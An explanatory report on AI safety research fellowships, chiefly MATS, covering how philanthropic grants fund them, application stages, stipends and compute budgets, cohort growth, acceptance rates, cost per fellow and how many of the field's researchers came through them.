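# Research fellowships as the route from AI safety grants to working researchers

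## What is an AI safety research fellowship, and how does it turn a grant into a researcher?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it is technical work on the systems themselves, and some, usually called AI governance, concerns the laws, standards and institutions around them. AI companies pay for their own safety teams, and philanthropy pays for much of the rest. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The field is still small, and BlueDot Impact, which runs free introductory courses, estimates that only a few thousand people work on the problem.

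A research fellowship is a placement, usually paid, in which a newcomer (the fellow) spends about three to six months on a research project under an established researcher (the mentor). Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes for people entering the field, counted around twenty such fellowships in 2026. The largest is MATS, an independent non-profit that brings fellows to Berkeley, California, or to London for ten to twelve weeks. It began in 2021-22 as SERI MATS, and its initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Most other fellowships have the same components, so we will follow one MATS place from the funder's grant to the fellow's first job and then look at how the others differ.

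### From the grant to the offer

Funding starts with a call for proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* includes a category for training and mentorship programmes, and lists MATS's Berkeley seminars among its past grants. The foundation intends this budget mainly for developing people rather than for direct research, though it expects many of the grants to produce some research.

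MATS then needs mentors, since every fellow must have one. Most mentors hold research jobs elsewhere, at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind or at non-profits such as Redwood Research. Mentors have to apply too. For the summer 2025 cohort, 115 prospective mentors applied, and 57 mentors took part, with 98 fellows between them. Each mentor or small team of mentors leads a stream, which is a single research agenda with a few related projects. MATS sorts the streams into seven tracks, which are Biosecurity, Empirical, Founding & Field-Building, Policy & Governance, Strategy & Forecasting, Systems Security and Theory.

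MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a stream in which the mentors are the funder's own programme officers. Instead of doing research in the laboratory sense, fellows process incoming grant proposals, interview outside experts and write assessments of possible grants.

Applicants to MATS go through three stages. For the winter 2027 cohort, the first was open from 18 August to 6 September 2026. MATS asks applicants for their background, two references, two written answers of roughly 200 to 600 words and a 20-minute reasoning test, and some tracks have a few more questions. Anyone over 18 may apply, from any country and without previous experience in AI safety. Applicants may not use a language model to write any part of the application unless a particular test allows it.

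The second stage depends on the track. Applicants to the Empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, take one or two standardised assessments of technical skill and "research taste", meaning a sense of which questions and methods are worth pursuing. The coding assessment alone takes three to five hours, and those who pass it choose and rank the streams they want. Applicants to the other six tracks skip the assessments and go straight to choosing streams, which involves answering questions from the mentors and sometimes writing a research proposal. Applicants can choose as many streams as they like, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

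In the third stage, from October to early November, mentors read the applications to their own streams. They often interview applicants or give them a work test, then rank those they would like to work with. MATS combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' and sends each successful applicant a single offer. MATS's staff therefore do the general screening, but mentors judge who could do the particular research they will supervise.

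### The twelve weeks

For the summer 2027 cohort, which runs from 1 June to 20 August, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, free housing and food, travel, and a $24,000 compute budget for rented processing power and paid access to AI models. The stipend works out at $1,600 a week, up from about $1,250 a week ($5,000 a month) in autumn 2026. For winter 2027, MATS capped compute spending at $8,000 a month in non-technical streams and $16,000 a month in technical ones, so a technical fellow could spend up to $48,000 on experiments in twelve weeks, two and a half times the summer 2027 stipend.

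Fellows receive a stipend rather than a wage. MATS tells them to regard it as a private grant from a non-profit for independent research and for taking part in an educational seminar programme. Fellows are responsible for paying any tax their own country charges on it.

Fellows work 40 hours a week. They choose a project with their mentor in the early weeks and are then expected to direct more and more of it themselves. The mentor meets them for at least an hour a week and answers messages in between, though some mentors help much more than others. Over twelve weeks, a fellow works 480 hours and has at least twelve hours of meetings with the mentor.

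Fellows also get support from a research manager, a MATS employee who meets most fellows and mentors weekly, keeps track of the project and helps when it stalls. Depending on the fellow, the manager may comment on a research plan, coach them on productivity, help with a conference submission or give career advice. The manager does not supply the mentor's expertise in the subject, but saves the mentor from spending limited time on scheduling or on a project that has drifted off course unnoticed.

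Fellows have two milestones, a research plan partway through and a symposium presentation at the end. MATS's *Program Overview* describes the 2024 plan as a short document, due about a month in, that had to set out a threat model (how the harm in question would come about), a theory of change (how the project would make that harm less likely) and the planned outputs. Other people in the field attend the symposium. The August 2025 symposium had ten talks and a poster session covering every project.

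### The extension and the job search

Fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. They need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess the two milestones double-blind. MATS pays $7,680 a month during the extension and continues to pay for compute.

Selection for the extension is much less strict than the initial selection. About 80% of those who apply get in, and MATS reports that roughly three quarters of all fellows continue. For most fellows, then, MATS lasts between nine and fifteen months, beginning with the advertised twelve-week programme. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend in MATS.

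Fellows then look for jobs. In 2024 MATS named four intended destinations: a post on an existing safety team, academic research, independent research on a grant, and founding a new organisation. Grants for independent research come from the same small group of funders, including Coefficient Giving. MATS has since added a residency, in effect a salaried but temporary research job, for up to 30 researchers a year who already have an agenda and need little supervision. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the pay at $155,000 to $285,000 a year for terms of 6 to 24 months.

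### Other kinds of fellowship

The fellowship most like MATS is Astra, which Constellation runs at its research centre in Berkeley. Like MATS, it is independent of any AI company and mostly in person, but it lasts five months and is more closely tied to hiring. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, host organisations pitch projects to the fellows at the start, and a separate team helps fellows find full-time work at the end. Constellation expects many fellows to join the participating organisations.

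Some AI companies run fellowships themselves. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, fellows spend four months on an empirical project that fits the company's research priorities, with Anthropic researchers as mentors. They mainly use open-source models and public interfaces, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, and aim for a public output such as a paper. Company programmes also overlap with independent ones. Several of the OpenAI and Anthropic mentors in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* take part through their employers' own fellowships, which those companies run with Constellation.

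SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, which a student or someone with a job can manage. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects and required no research experience.

Governance fellowships use the same format for policy questions. At GovAI, a research centre in London, fellows spend two weeks surveying the field and then choose their own topic with a supervisor's advice. At the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, fellows normally join a supervisor's existing work. IAPS also has an applied track for people who would rather run workshops or help with policy memos than write a report. ERA, in Cambridge, takes both governance and technical fellows.

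These programmes also differ in who picks the fellow. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, staff select the cohort and propose matches, but mentors make the final decision on whether to work with a given fellow. At ERA, according to *About the Fellowship*, staff choose the fellows through essays and two interviews, and look for mentors only after filling the places. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lists a written application with a reasoning test, a paid work test and an interview.

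The full-time programmes offered these terms in their most recent rounds:

| Programme | Length and place | Payment to the fellow |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, Berkeley or London | $19,200, plus housing |
| Astra, from Constellation | 5 months, Berkeley | $8,400 a month |
| Anthropic Fellows, as listed by the University of Chicago | 4 months, Berkeley or London | $3,850 a week in the US, £2,310 in the UK |
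| GovAI | 3 months, London | £12,000 |
| IAPS | 3 months, Washington, London or remote | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London |
| ERA | 10 weeks, Cambridge | £10,000 |

Anthropic's weekly rate in the US is well over twice that of MATS, though free housing in Berkeley narrows the difference.

### What comes before a fellowship

Kairos and Constellation describe a "well-worn trajectory" into research: a BlueDot course, then ARENA, SPAR, MATS and finally a junior research job. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course is free and online, and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks, with reading, writing and discussion in groups of about eight. BlueDot says its graduates go on to programs including MATS, Astra, Anthropic Fellows, SPAR and ERA.

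Thirty hours of reading and discussion will not teach someone to run experiments on a language model. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline by Meeting People Where*, a paper from another training programme, TARA, argues that there is a large gap between introductory courses, which cannot give hands-on practice, and programmes like MATS, which expect substantial technical skill on arrival. MATS does not require a particular background, but applicants to its Empirical track must pass a coding test that takes several hours.

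Bootcamps supply that practice. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs a five-week course in London. The May and June 2026 course began with an optional week on neural networks, followed by a week each on the internal workings of language models, on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outcomes) and on testing models for dangerous abilities. Participants spent the last week on a project. ARENA had 571 applications, and 26 people finished. Its staff say it is not a true entry-level programme. Twelve of the 26 held or were working towards a doctorate, and eight came from AI safety jobs or other fellowships.

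People do not always take the steps in order, and some take the same kind of step twice. Severin Field, for example, completed MATS before becoming an IAPS fellow. Low acceptance rates help explain why people repeat fellowships. Larkin cites a May 2026 roadmap that puts acceptance at 3 to 10% for selective full-time programmes, closer to 20% for part-time remote ones, and about 1.6% for Anthropic Fellows.

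### Why fund a fellowship and not something else

Funders have other ways to get more safety researchers besides fellowships, and Coefficient Giving uses several. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* summarises its capacity-building call as covering grants ranging from small ones for individuals to multi-year ones for organisations. Another Coefficient Giving programme, *Career Development and Transition Funding*, pays individuals directly, and Granted AI's grant directory, *1,000+ Opportunities*, lists graduate study among the things the programme covers. BlueDot Impact makes grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into the field.

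Grants to individuals are hard to award well because the funder's staff must judge, mostly on paper, whether a stranger has promise in a specialised area of research. If the money goes to MATS instead, researchers in that area read the applications and set the tests, and they have a reason to choose carefully because they will work with the fellows they select. Fellows also get a supervisor, an office and colleagues, which the holder of an individual grant has to arrange alone.

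A PhD provides far more supervision than any fellowship, and the number of doctoral students at ARENA suggests that many people do both. But a PhD grant commits several years of money to one student before anyone knows how the research will go, while a fellowship commits only twelve weeks of it. The decision about the next 6 to 12 months can then be based on a research plan, a poster and a mentor's opinion.

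The most direct route is to pay an organisation to hire someone it trusts, but it often can't tell which junior candidates to trust. Kairos and Constellation point out that a fellowship gives researchers a track record and employers a hiring signal. A mentor who has seen someone deal with three months of failed experiments knows things about them that an interview wouldn't reveal. Michael Chen worked with METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, during the Astra fellowship and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Aryan Bhatt had a mentor from Redwood Research, took a job there, and now runs a team and mentors Astra fellows himself. Both accounts come from Constellation's recruiting material, so they are good evidence that fellowships can lead to research jobs, but not of how often this happens.

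Letting mentors choose fellows also has drawbacks. Mentors will tend to favour applicants who can help with their own agenda over the next few months, and those may not be the people the field most needs. When a mentor works for Anthropic or OpenAI, a philanthropic grant to an independent fellowship also pays for a long trial of someone a rich company may then hire.

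## How fast did the fellowships grow?

MATS began in the winter of 2021-22 with one mentor and about a dozen participants. For summer 2026 it planned to take 120 fellows with 100 mentors, and 2,210 people applied. In between, the cohort nearly doubled in the winter of 2022-23, stayed at about 60 through 2023, and rose to about 90 in summer 2024. Other organisations were starting fellowships too, and one projection put the total for 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500 fellows. That total includes part-time places and people who do several fellowships, so it represents far fewer new full-time researchers.

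### From a trial at Stanford to an independent charity

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford University group concerned with global catastrophes, started MATS, then short for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, as a trial. According to a December 2021 post by SERI, participants worked ten paid hours a week for six weeks under a single mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. SERI found them by asking mentors on an introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, to name promising students, whom it then interviewed.

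Each participant wrote an explanation and extension of an existing piece of research, usually a forum post. Hubinger judged the results and chose who would go on to a two-month programme on problems from Hubinger's own list. SERI expected 10 to 15 posts, so the trial probably had about that many participants. A later survey gives a rough idea of how many went on to the programme. MATS (2024) had answers from 72 former fellows, or 46% of everyone from the first four programmes, which makes about 157 in total. The second, third and fourth cohorts had 149 fellows between them, which leaves about eight for the first, or a few more if some of them came back for a later cohort.

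At this stage SERI wanted theorists who would reason about alignment from first principles rather than run experiments. Open Philanthropy supported the programme with three grants totalling $195,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that helped with the finances.

MATS counts summer 2022 as its first full-scale programme. By then SERI (2022) was taking open applications, and each mentor set selection questions. The 31 fellows had seven mentors and spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. The next winter MATS had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, and added a team of coaches to help fellows whose research had stalled. The research manager role in later cohorts developed from that team.

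SERI MATS (2023) still used the Stanford name when it opened applications for summer 2023, but the staff had dropped it by the time they reviewed that cohort. MATS became an independent charity in 2024, and *Guang-Yuan Hao*, its profile of a fellow from that summer, dates the incorporation to the summer cohort. By then the programme had moved well beyond theory, and that cohort had at least four mentors in AI governance.

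MATS (2025) still described itself as twice-yearly. Its first autumn cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026, part of what MATS (2026) called a shift to three fellowships a year. That cohort also introduced the Biosecurity track and the Founding & Field-Building track. The next cohort starts on 19 January 2027. Three cohorts of 120 would make 360 fellows a year, compared with 123 in summer 2023 and the following winter combined.

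### MATS cohort by cohort

MATS's own staff wrote the two most detailed records. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) and *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) each give the numbers of applicants, admissions and mentors for one cohort. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications for the next five cohorts. The last column shows the number of fellows divided by the number of applications.

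| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Applications | Fellows per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021-22 | 10 to 15 in the trial (estimate) | 1 | by referral | – |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | – | – |
| Winter 2022-23 | 58 | 17 | – | – |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 461 | 13 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 to 23 | 429 | 15 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 1,184 | 8 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 80 (planned) | – | 878 | 9 |
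| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1,454 | 7 |
| Winter 2026 | – | – | 1,296 | – |
| Summer 2026 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) | 2,210 | 5 |

From summer 2022 to summer 2026, the number of fellows grew by about 40% a year on average. Between summer 2023, the first cohort with an application count, and summer 2026, the number of fellows doubled, applications rose almost fivefold, and the number of mentors rose more than sixfold. Summer cohorts tend to attract more applicants than winter ones, so comparing summers with summers is safer. Summer applications more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, then grew by 23% the next year and 52% the year after.

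Some of these numbers are uncertain. The winter 2023-24 retrospective gives 20 mentors in its summary and 23 in the body. The cohorts from summer 2022 to summer 2025 add up to about 480 fellows, but when MATS advertised the summer 2026 programme, it gave a total of 446 over four years. Repeat attendance and the use of planned figures for one cohort could each explain some of the gap.

Headcount also understates the growth, because fellows now stay longer. In summer 2023, 60 fellows did about eight weeks of research in Berkeley or remotely, and MATS accepted 25 of them for an extension of about fifteen weeks. That comes to roughly 855 fellow-weeks, excluding a month of remote training beforehand. In summer 2026 the main programme lasted twelve weeks. If three quarters of the 120 fellows continue for at least six months, in line with MATS's usual rate, the total comes to about 3,800 fellow-weeks,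 roughly four times the 2023 figure from twice as many fellows.

### How hard is it to get in?

Acceptance rates fell because applications rose much faster than places. In summer 2023, 69 of 461 applicants (15%) got into the training phase, a month of remote study before the research began. Some mentors then made a second selection, and 60 people (13% of applicants) reached the research phase. The 15% for winter 2023-24 is for the research phase, so the comparable figure for summer is 13%, and getting into that phase became slightly easier that winter.

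Acceptance rates also varied widely between mentors, from 2.6% to 33% in winter 2023-24. The previous summer, one mentor found no applicant good enough to accept. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, accepted 30 people for a month of training in winter 2023-24 and kept ten for the research phase.

The MATS application process for summer 2026 had three stages. About 600 of the 2,210 applicants (27%) reached the last stage, and about 120 of those (20%) received an offer, or 5.4% of all applicants. According to MATS (2026), this was the first time it reviewed applications centrally instead of having each stream review its own. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then graded the rest against written criteria.

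In the Empirical track, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS also adjusted the research score for relevance, so applicants with directly relevant experience kept all of it, those from an adjacent field kept 85%, and those from a distant field kept 60%. Only the highest scorers could then apply to individual streams, where mentors ranked them. About 1,600 people were eliminated before any mentor reviewed their application.

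MATS's acceptance rate fell from 13% to 5.4%, which doesn't show that the program became more than twice as hard to enter, because the two applicant pools differ. In 2023 most mentors set demanding questions and tasks, which deterred some applicants. By summer 2026 MATS had shortened the first form so that most people finished it in one to two hours (MATS, 2026). A shorter form attracts more people with little chance of success, and they lower the acceptance rate without making entry harder for strong candidates.

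Applicants' formal qualifications did not fall as the pool grew, at least up to winter 2026. The share with doctoral-level education rose from 20% for summer 2024 to 28% for winter 2026, while the share whose highest level was a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. MATS describes a trend towards less formally qualified applicants, but its own table contradicts this. The doctoral share dropped to 8% for summer 2026, but the listed categories cover only three quarters of applicants, so the drop may come from how MATS recorded education that year.

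### The other fellowships and the projection for 2026

By winter 2023-24, MATS had a competitor in Berkeley, the Astra Fellowship, which Constellation ran at the same time. One MATS fellow named Astra as the likely alternative if MATS had not existed. Constellation later closed Astra, then relaunched it.

The twenty fellowships that Kairos and Constellation counted include MATS, Astra, SPAR, GovAI, IAPS, ERA and the Anthropic Fellows Program. They also include LASR Labs and Pivotal, which both run programmes in London; PIBBSS, which brings in researchers from other disciplines; AI Safety Camp, Algoverse, FIG and MARS; and fellowships from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Apart. Some run more than once a year. GovAI, for example, has a summer and a winter round.

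Kairos and Constellation expected AI safety research fellowships to have 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. This forecast comes from a separate analysis that combined public and private information about the programmes and extrapolated from actual numbers up to late 2024, so the data for at least some programmes were more than a year old. The two organisations cited the forecast when announcing their own programme for non-research work. They argued that the field has too few routes into such work, for which they counted about seven fellowships with around 300 places. Their argument would hold equally well with 1,500 research fellows, so it doesn't help confirm the exact number.

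Three MATS cohorts of 120 would make 360 fellows, or 14 to 18% of the projection. The other nineteen programmes would then need to average 86 to 113 fellows a year, about as many as MATS took in summer 2025. Programmes with large part-time intakes probably supply much of the remainder. SPAR alone offered more than 130 projects for spring 2026. The projection counts SPAR participants and MATS fellows equally, although SPAR participants work part-time for a total of about 60 to 260 hours each, compared with 480 in the main MATS programme.

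The year's total counts fellowship places rather than people, so someone who does SPAR in spring and MATS in autumn, a common sequence, is counted twice. Many fellows are also not ready for a full-time job afterwards. Almost half of the winter 2023-24 MATS cohort were still students, and some of them planned to return to their degrees.

These adjustments matter because the field is small. Kairos and Constellation put the number of AI safety researchers at a few thousand, so if 2,000 to 2,500 new people had joined in 2026 and stayed, the field would have grown by half or more. But a three-month fellowship is a quarter of a year's work, so even if every place were full-time, the projection amounts to at most 500 to 625 years of research time before any extensions.

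### Why the numbers rose

Funding and mentors' time both limited how many fellows MATS could take in 2023. Its staff called mentor time the main bottleneck for the summer cohort, though funding also capped the number of places. For the winter cohort they named both as bottlenecks, and mentors would have taken more fellows than MATS could pay for. After surveying former fellows about what they would have accepted, MATS cut the winter stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 extra places. Without the cut, the cohort would have had about 45 fellows, fewer than the summer before. The staff described the applicants who narrowly missed out as "generally quite talented", so a larger budget would have meant more fellows straight away.

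The number of fellows rose to about 90 in summer 2024, as the budget grew and the number of mentors roughly doubled. The effects of these two changes are hard to separate. Rocket and colleagues explain that the number of fellows depends on how much funders give, which depends partly on how much they like that cohort's mentors.

More researchers became willing to mentor. MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors for winter 2024-25. Together they wanted 223 fellows, nearly three times the 80 MATS expected to admit. The number of prospective mentors rose to 115 for summer 2025. Some of the new mentors were former MATS fellows. Jessica Rumbelow was a fellow in summer 2022, and Jesse Hoogland and Asa Cooper Stickland were fellows the following winter. All three were mentors by winter 2023-24, within two years of MATS's first full-scale cohort.

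Some of the 100 mentors planned for summer 2026 will share fellows. MATS describes a "megastream" in which researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere share one application and often supervise projects together. This helps explain why the number of fellows per mentor fell from four in summer 2023 to just over one.

The timing of the growth in applications only partly fits the obvious explanation, public interest in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For summer 2023, MATS (2023) also advertised more widely than before, with a post on Twitter and a mention on Rob Miles's AI safety channels on YouTube and TikTok. Before applications closed, MATS had yet to see a large influx from these sources. It had 461 applicants for that summer and 429 for the following winter, then received 1,184 applications for summer 2024. Some of the people who became interested in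 2023 may have needed a year of courses and practice before applying.

Kairos and Constellation link the field's higher profile to the rapid improvement of AI models and to the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Situational Awareness* came out in June 2024, too late to influence that summer's applications. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, about two weeks before the summer 2025 deadline. These publications could have contributed more to the rise in applications for summer 2026, when the application was also shorter.

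A growing pool of past applicants also adds to the count. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 people, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants, had applied before. The other roughly 1,640 were first-time applicants, more than the total applications for any earlier cohort.

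## Are fellowships the main way grant money becomes researchers, and what does each one cost?

Fellowships are a major route into AI safety, but surveys and headcounts do not show that they are the main one. They offer more places each year than the number of jobs the field appears to add, and the number of former MATS fellows alone may equal a fifth of the field's workforce. In late 2025, MATS put the cost of an additional fellow at $40,800. Including the extension and the higher payments for 2027 brings that to roughly $100,000, and nearly all of the money comes from Coefficient Giving.

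### Who paid for MATS

MATS had no charity of its own until 2024, so Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid other organisations to help run it. The grants to one of them, the non-profit AI Safety Support, seem to show funding shrinking while the cohorts grew. Open Philanthropy gave it $1.54 million for the third cohort in winter 2022-23, $1.24 million for the fourth in summer 2023, and $0.73 million for winter 2023-24.

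But the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which handled MATS's finances, received separate grants for the same cohorts. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.05 million for the third cohort. Two Good Ventures grant pages list more: *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* lists $0.43 million for the fourth cohort, and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* lists $2.64 million for the following winter's cohort. Coefficient Giving mainly distributes money from the Good Ventures foundation, so these grants come from the same funder.

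BERI had also received about $1 million for the summer 2022 cohort, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. Conjecture, an AI safety company, hosted extensions in London for two cohorts. Open Philanthropy paid it $457,380 for office space and operations for the first extension. The grant for the second was $245,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*.

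| Cohort | AI Safety Support | BERI | Conjecture | Total | Fellows | Grants per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | $1,008,127 | $457,380 | $1,465,507 | 31 | $47,000 |
| Winter 2022-23 | $1,538,000 | $2,047,268 | $245,000 | $3,830,268 | 58 | $66,000 |
| Summer 2023 | $1,240,840 | $428,942 | – | $1,669,782 | 60 | $28,000 |
| Winter 2023-24 | $732,631 | $2,641,368 | – | $3,373,999 | 63 | $54,000 |

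Over these four cohorts, the foundation granted about $49,000 per fellow. The figures for single cohorts are less reliable because MATS may have carried money over from one to the next. That could explain why the summer 2023 cohort looks cheap after an expensive winter cohort.

In 2024 MATS began to receive grants directly. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists $3.38 million for the summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 cohorts, or about $20,000 for each of their roughly 170 fellows. Two more grants, totalling $2.32 million, paid for research expenses in the winter cohort, adding about $29,000 for each of its 80 planned fellows. (Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* lists $660,000 for the same purpose in December 2024, which may be part of that total.) AI Safety Support was also still receiving money for MATS. Longterm Wiki, which copies grant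 records, lists a $709,567 payment to it in October 2024 for an extension.

The largest grant is $23.6 million over two years from May 2025, according to a grant aggregator. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists a payment of $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving in July 2025. That is about half the total, which is consistent with a grant paid in two yearly instalments.

MATS received $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025, up from $6.2 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave about $20.0 million of the 2025 total, or 96%. Other donors in 2025 included BERI ($450,000), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($289,000) and the Cooperative AI Foundation ($68,294). Founders Pledge had given $584,000 at the end of 2024. AI companies contributed in kind, with OpenAI giving product access that MATS valued at $120,000, Google about $100,000 in credits for its models and Anthropic about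 $35,000.

### Fellowships within the wider budget

MATS is one of many grantees of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which aims to get more capable people working on catastrophic risks. Asya Bergal, who works on the team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that it gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The $20.0 million MATS received that year is at most 13% of the total.

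Bergal's list of the biggest grantees includes MATS and Constellation, but also BlueDot Impact, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, a London office for safety researchers, a journalism programme and many university groups. Some of these others received more than any fellowship. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists $25.6 million for BlueDot in June 2025, slightly more than MATS's two-year grant. It also lists $6.65 million for FAR.AI, which runs research workshops, to do field-building. Three smaller summer fellowships on the same list, at PIBBSS, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the University of Chicago, received $2.3 million in total.

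So most of the capacity-building money goes to work other than fellowships, such as persuading people to consider the field, teaching them the basics and introducing them to researchers. Fellowships depend on that earlier work for their applicants, but their grants don't pay for it.

### The cost of a fellow and of a person placed

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, gave the figure of $40,800 per fellow in an appeal for donations to expand the 2026 cohorts. MATS now reports that 75% of fellows from before 2026 work in AI safety, so the cost per person placed in the field is $40,800 divided by 0.75, or about $54,000. With the 80% that Kidd gave for fellows from before 2025, it would be $51,000. Both results count fellows who would have entered the field anyway. If that were true of half of those placed, the cost of each additional researcher would double.

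Kidd's number is the marginal cost of adding one fellow to an existing programme. It leaves out what MATS would pay without the extra fellow, such as most of its management, its software and the design of its admissions tests. It is the right figure for a donor deciding whether to fund a few extra places, but it is too low for judging whether the whole programme is worth its budget or for estimating what a new fellowship would cost to start.

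Kidd's $40,800 is also out of date. For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, which would leave $13,800 of that figure for housing, food, travel and extra staff time. For summer 2027, the $19,200 stipend and $24,000 compute budget alone total $43,200. If the remaining costs are still $13,800, each additional fellow costs $57,000 and each person placed costs $76,000. The real costs may be a little lower because some fellows won't spend their whole compute budget.

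The extension adds more than that. At $7,680 a month, the stipend for 6 to 12 months costs $46,000 to $92,000. About three quarters of fellows continue, so the average over all fellows is $35,000 to $69,000. Adding this to the $57,000 gives roughly $92,000 to $126,000 per fellow, and $122,000 to $168,000 per person placed, excluding any compute during the extension. The October 2024 grant to AI Safety Support suggests that these figures are about right, since it covered up to ten mentors and fellows and so provided at least $71,000 each.

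MATS's income points to a similar cost. Kidd described a programme that takes 100 fellows twice a year, and dividing the 2025 income of $20.9 million by 200 gives about $104,000 per fellow. Donations in a year can differ from spending, and MATS may have saved some of the money for later cohorts. But the 2025 income does not include the whole two-year grant, because the July payment was only half of it.

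The cost per fellow has risen sharply since 2023, mostly because fellows stay longer. Open Philanthropy's grants for the two cohorts that began in 2023 come to about $41,000 per fellow. Fellows in that summer's cohort averaged about 14 weeks of research, including extensions, so each week cost roughly $2,900. Fellows now average about 32 weeks and cost $104,000 each, or about $3,300 a week. The weekly cost has therefore risen by something like 15%, though both averages rest on incomplete accounts.

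MATS's budget does not include the salaries that employers pay most mentors while they supervise, or the hours that unsuccessful applicants spend on forms and tests.

Whether $122,000 to $168,000 is a lot depends mainly on how long people stay in the field. A single year in MATS's own residency can pay more than that. If someone leaves after a year, the fellowship may have cost as much as all the work that followed. If they stay for ten years, employers will spend far more on their salary than the fellowship cost, so a programme that picked slightly better people could easily justify a higher price.

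### How many people work in AI safety?

If fellowships are the main route, former fellows should make up a large part of the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of the field's size. Stephen McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to list every organisation he could find that did substantial work on AI safety, then estimated from their websites how many full-time staff worked on it. In September 2025 he counted about 1,100 people, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 was 400 in total.

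The count has errors in both directions. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons and a fellowship, appears twice in the technical list, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on risks from very advanced AI. Other readers thought the total was too low. One, who works on technical safety at a university, pointed out that many academics do such research outside self-described AI safety organisations, and that the list probably missed Chinese institutes. McAleese agreed that he had counted the staff of AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field.

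Newer estimates are higher but much vaguer. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives "over a thousand" for 2025, compared with a few dozen in 2017, while BlueDot Impact, Kairos and Constellation all say a few thousand in 2026. The field has certainly grown since September 2025, but it is unlikely to have doubled or tripled within a year. Most of the difference probably comes from how each source defines working on AI safety.

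By McAleese's figures, the field grew by a net 230 or so people a year between 2022 and 2025. MATS alone took nearly that many fellows a year by the end of the period. If the field has 3,000 people and is still growing at the 40% a year implied by McAleese's totals, it would add about 1,200 people in 2026, well below the 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship places that Kairos and Constellation expected. Part-time places and repeat fellows narrow the gap, but there are easily enough fellows to fill every new job, and other routes still supply some of the new staff.

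### How much of the field came through a fellowship?

MATS had about 300 fellows before 2025. If 80% of them work in AI safety, as Kidd reported, that is about 240 people, equal to 22% of McAleese's estimate of 1,100 for the field and about a third of the increase since 2022. These figures are probably close to the upper limit of MATS's share, because some of the 240 are doctoral students or independent researchers whom McAleese's method would miss, and some already worked in the field before they joined MATS. If the field has 3,000 people, the share is 8%. Adding former fellows of GovAI, ERA, Astra and the other programmes would raise it, but nobody has counted how many people did more than one programme.

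A similar calculation for BlueDot Impact shows how misleading such figures can be. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs. That is about 90% of the field as McAleese counted it, and adding MATS's 240 gives more people than he found in total. Many people took a BlueDot course before MATS, so both organisations count them, and BlueDot probably also uses a wider definition of an AI safety job. The same reasoning that makes MATS the main route would make BlueDot's introductory courses an even more important one.

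In 2023, Coefficient Giving's team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and asked each to name the four most important influences on their career. According to Bergal, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named a conference run by the effective altruism movement. Only six people, or 2%, named SERI MATS.

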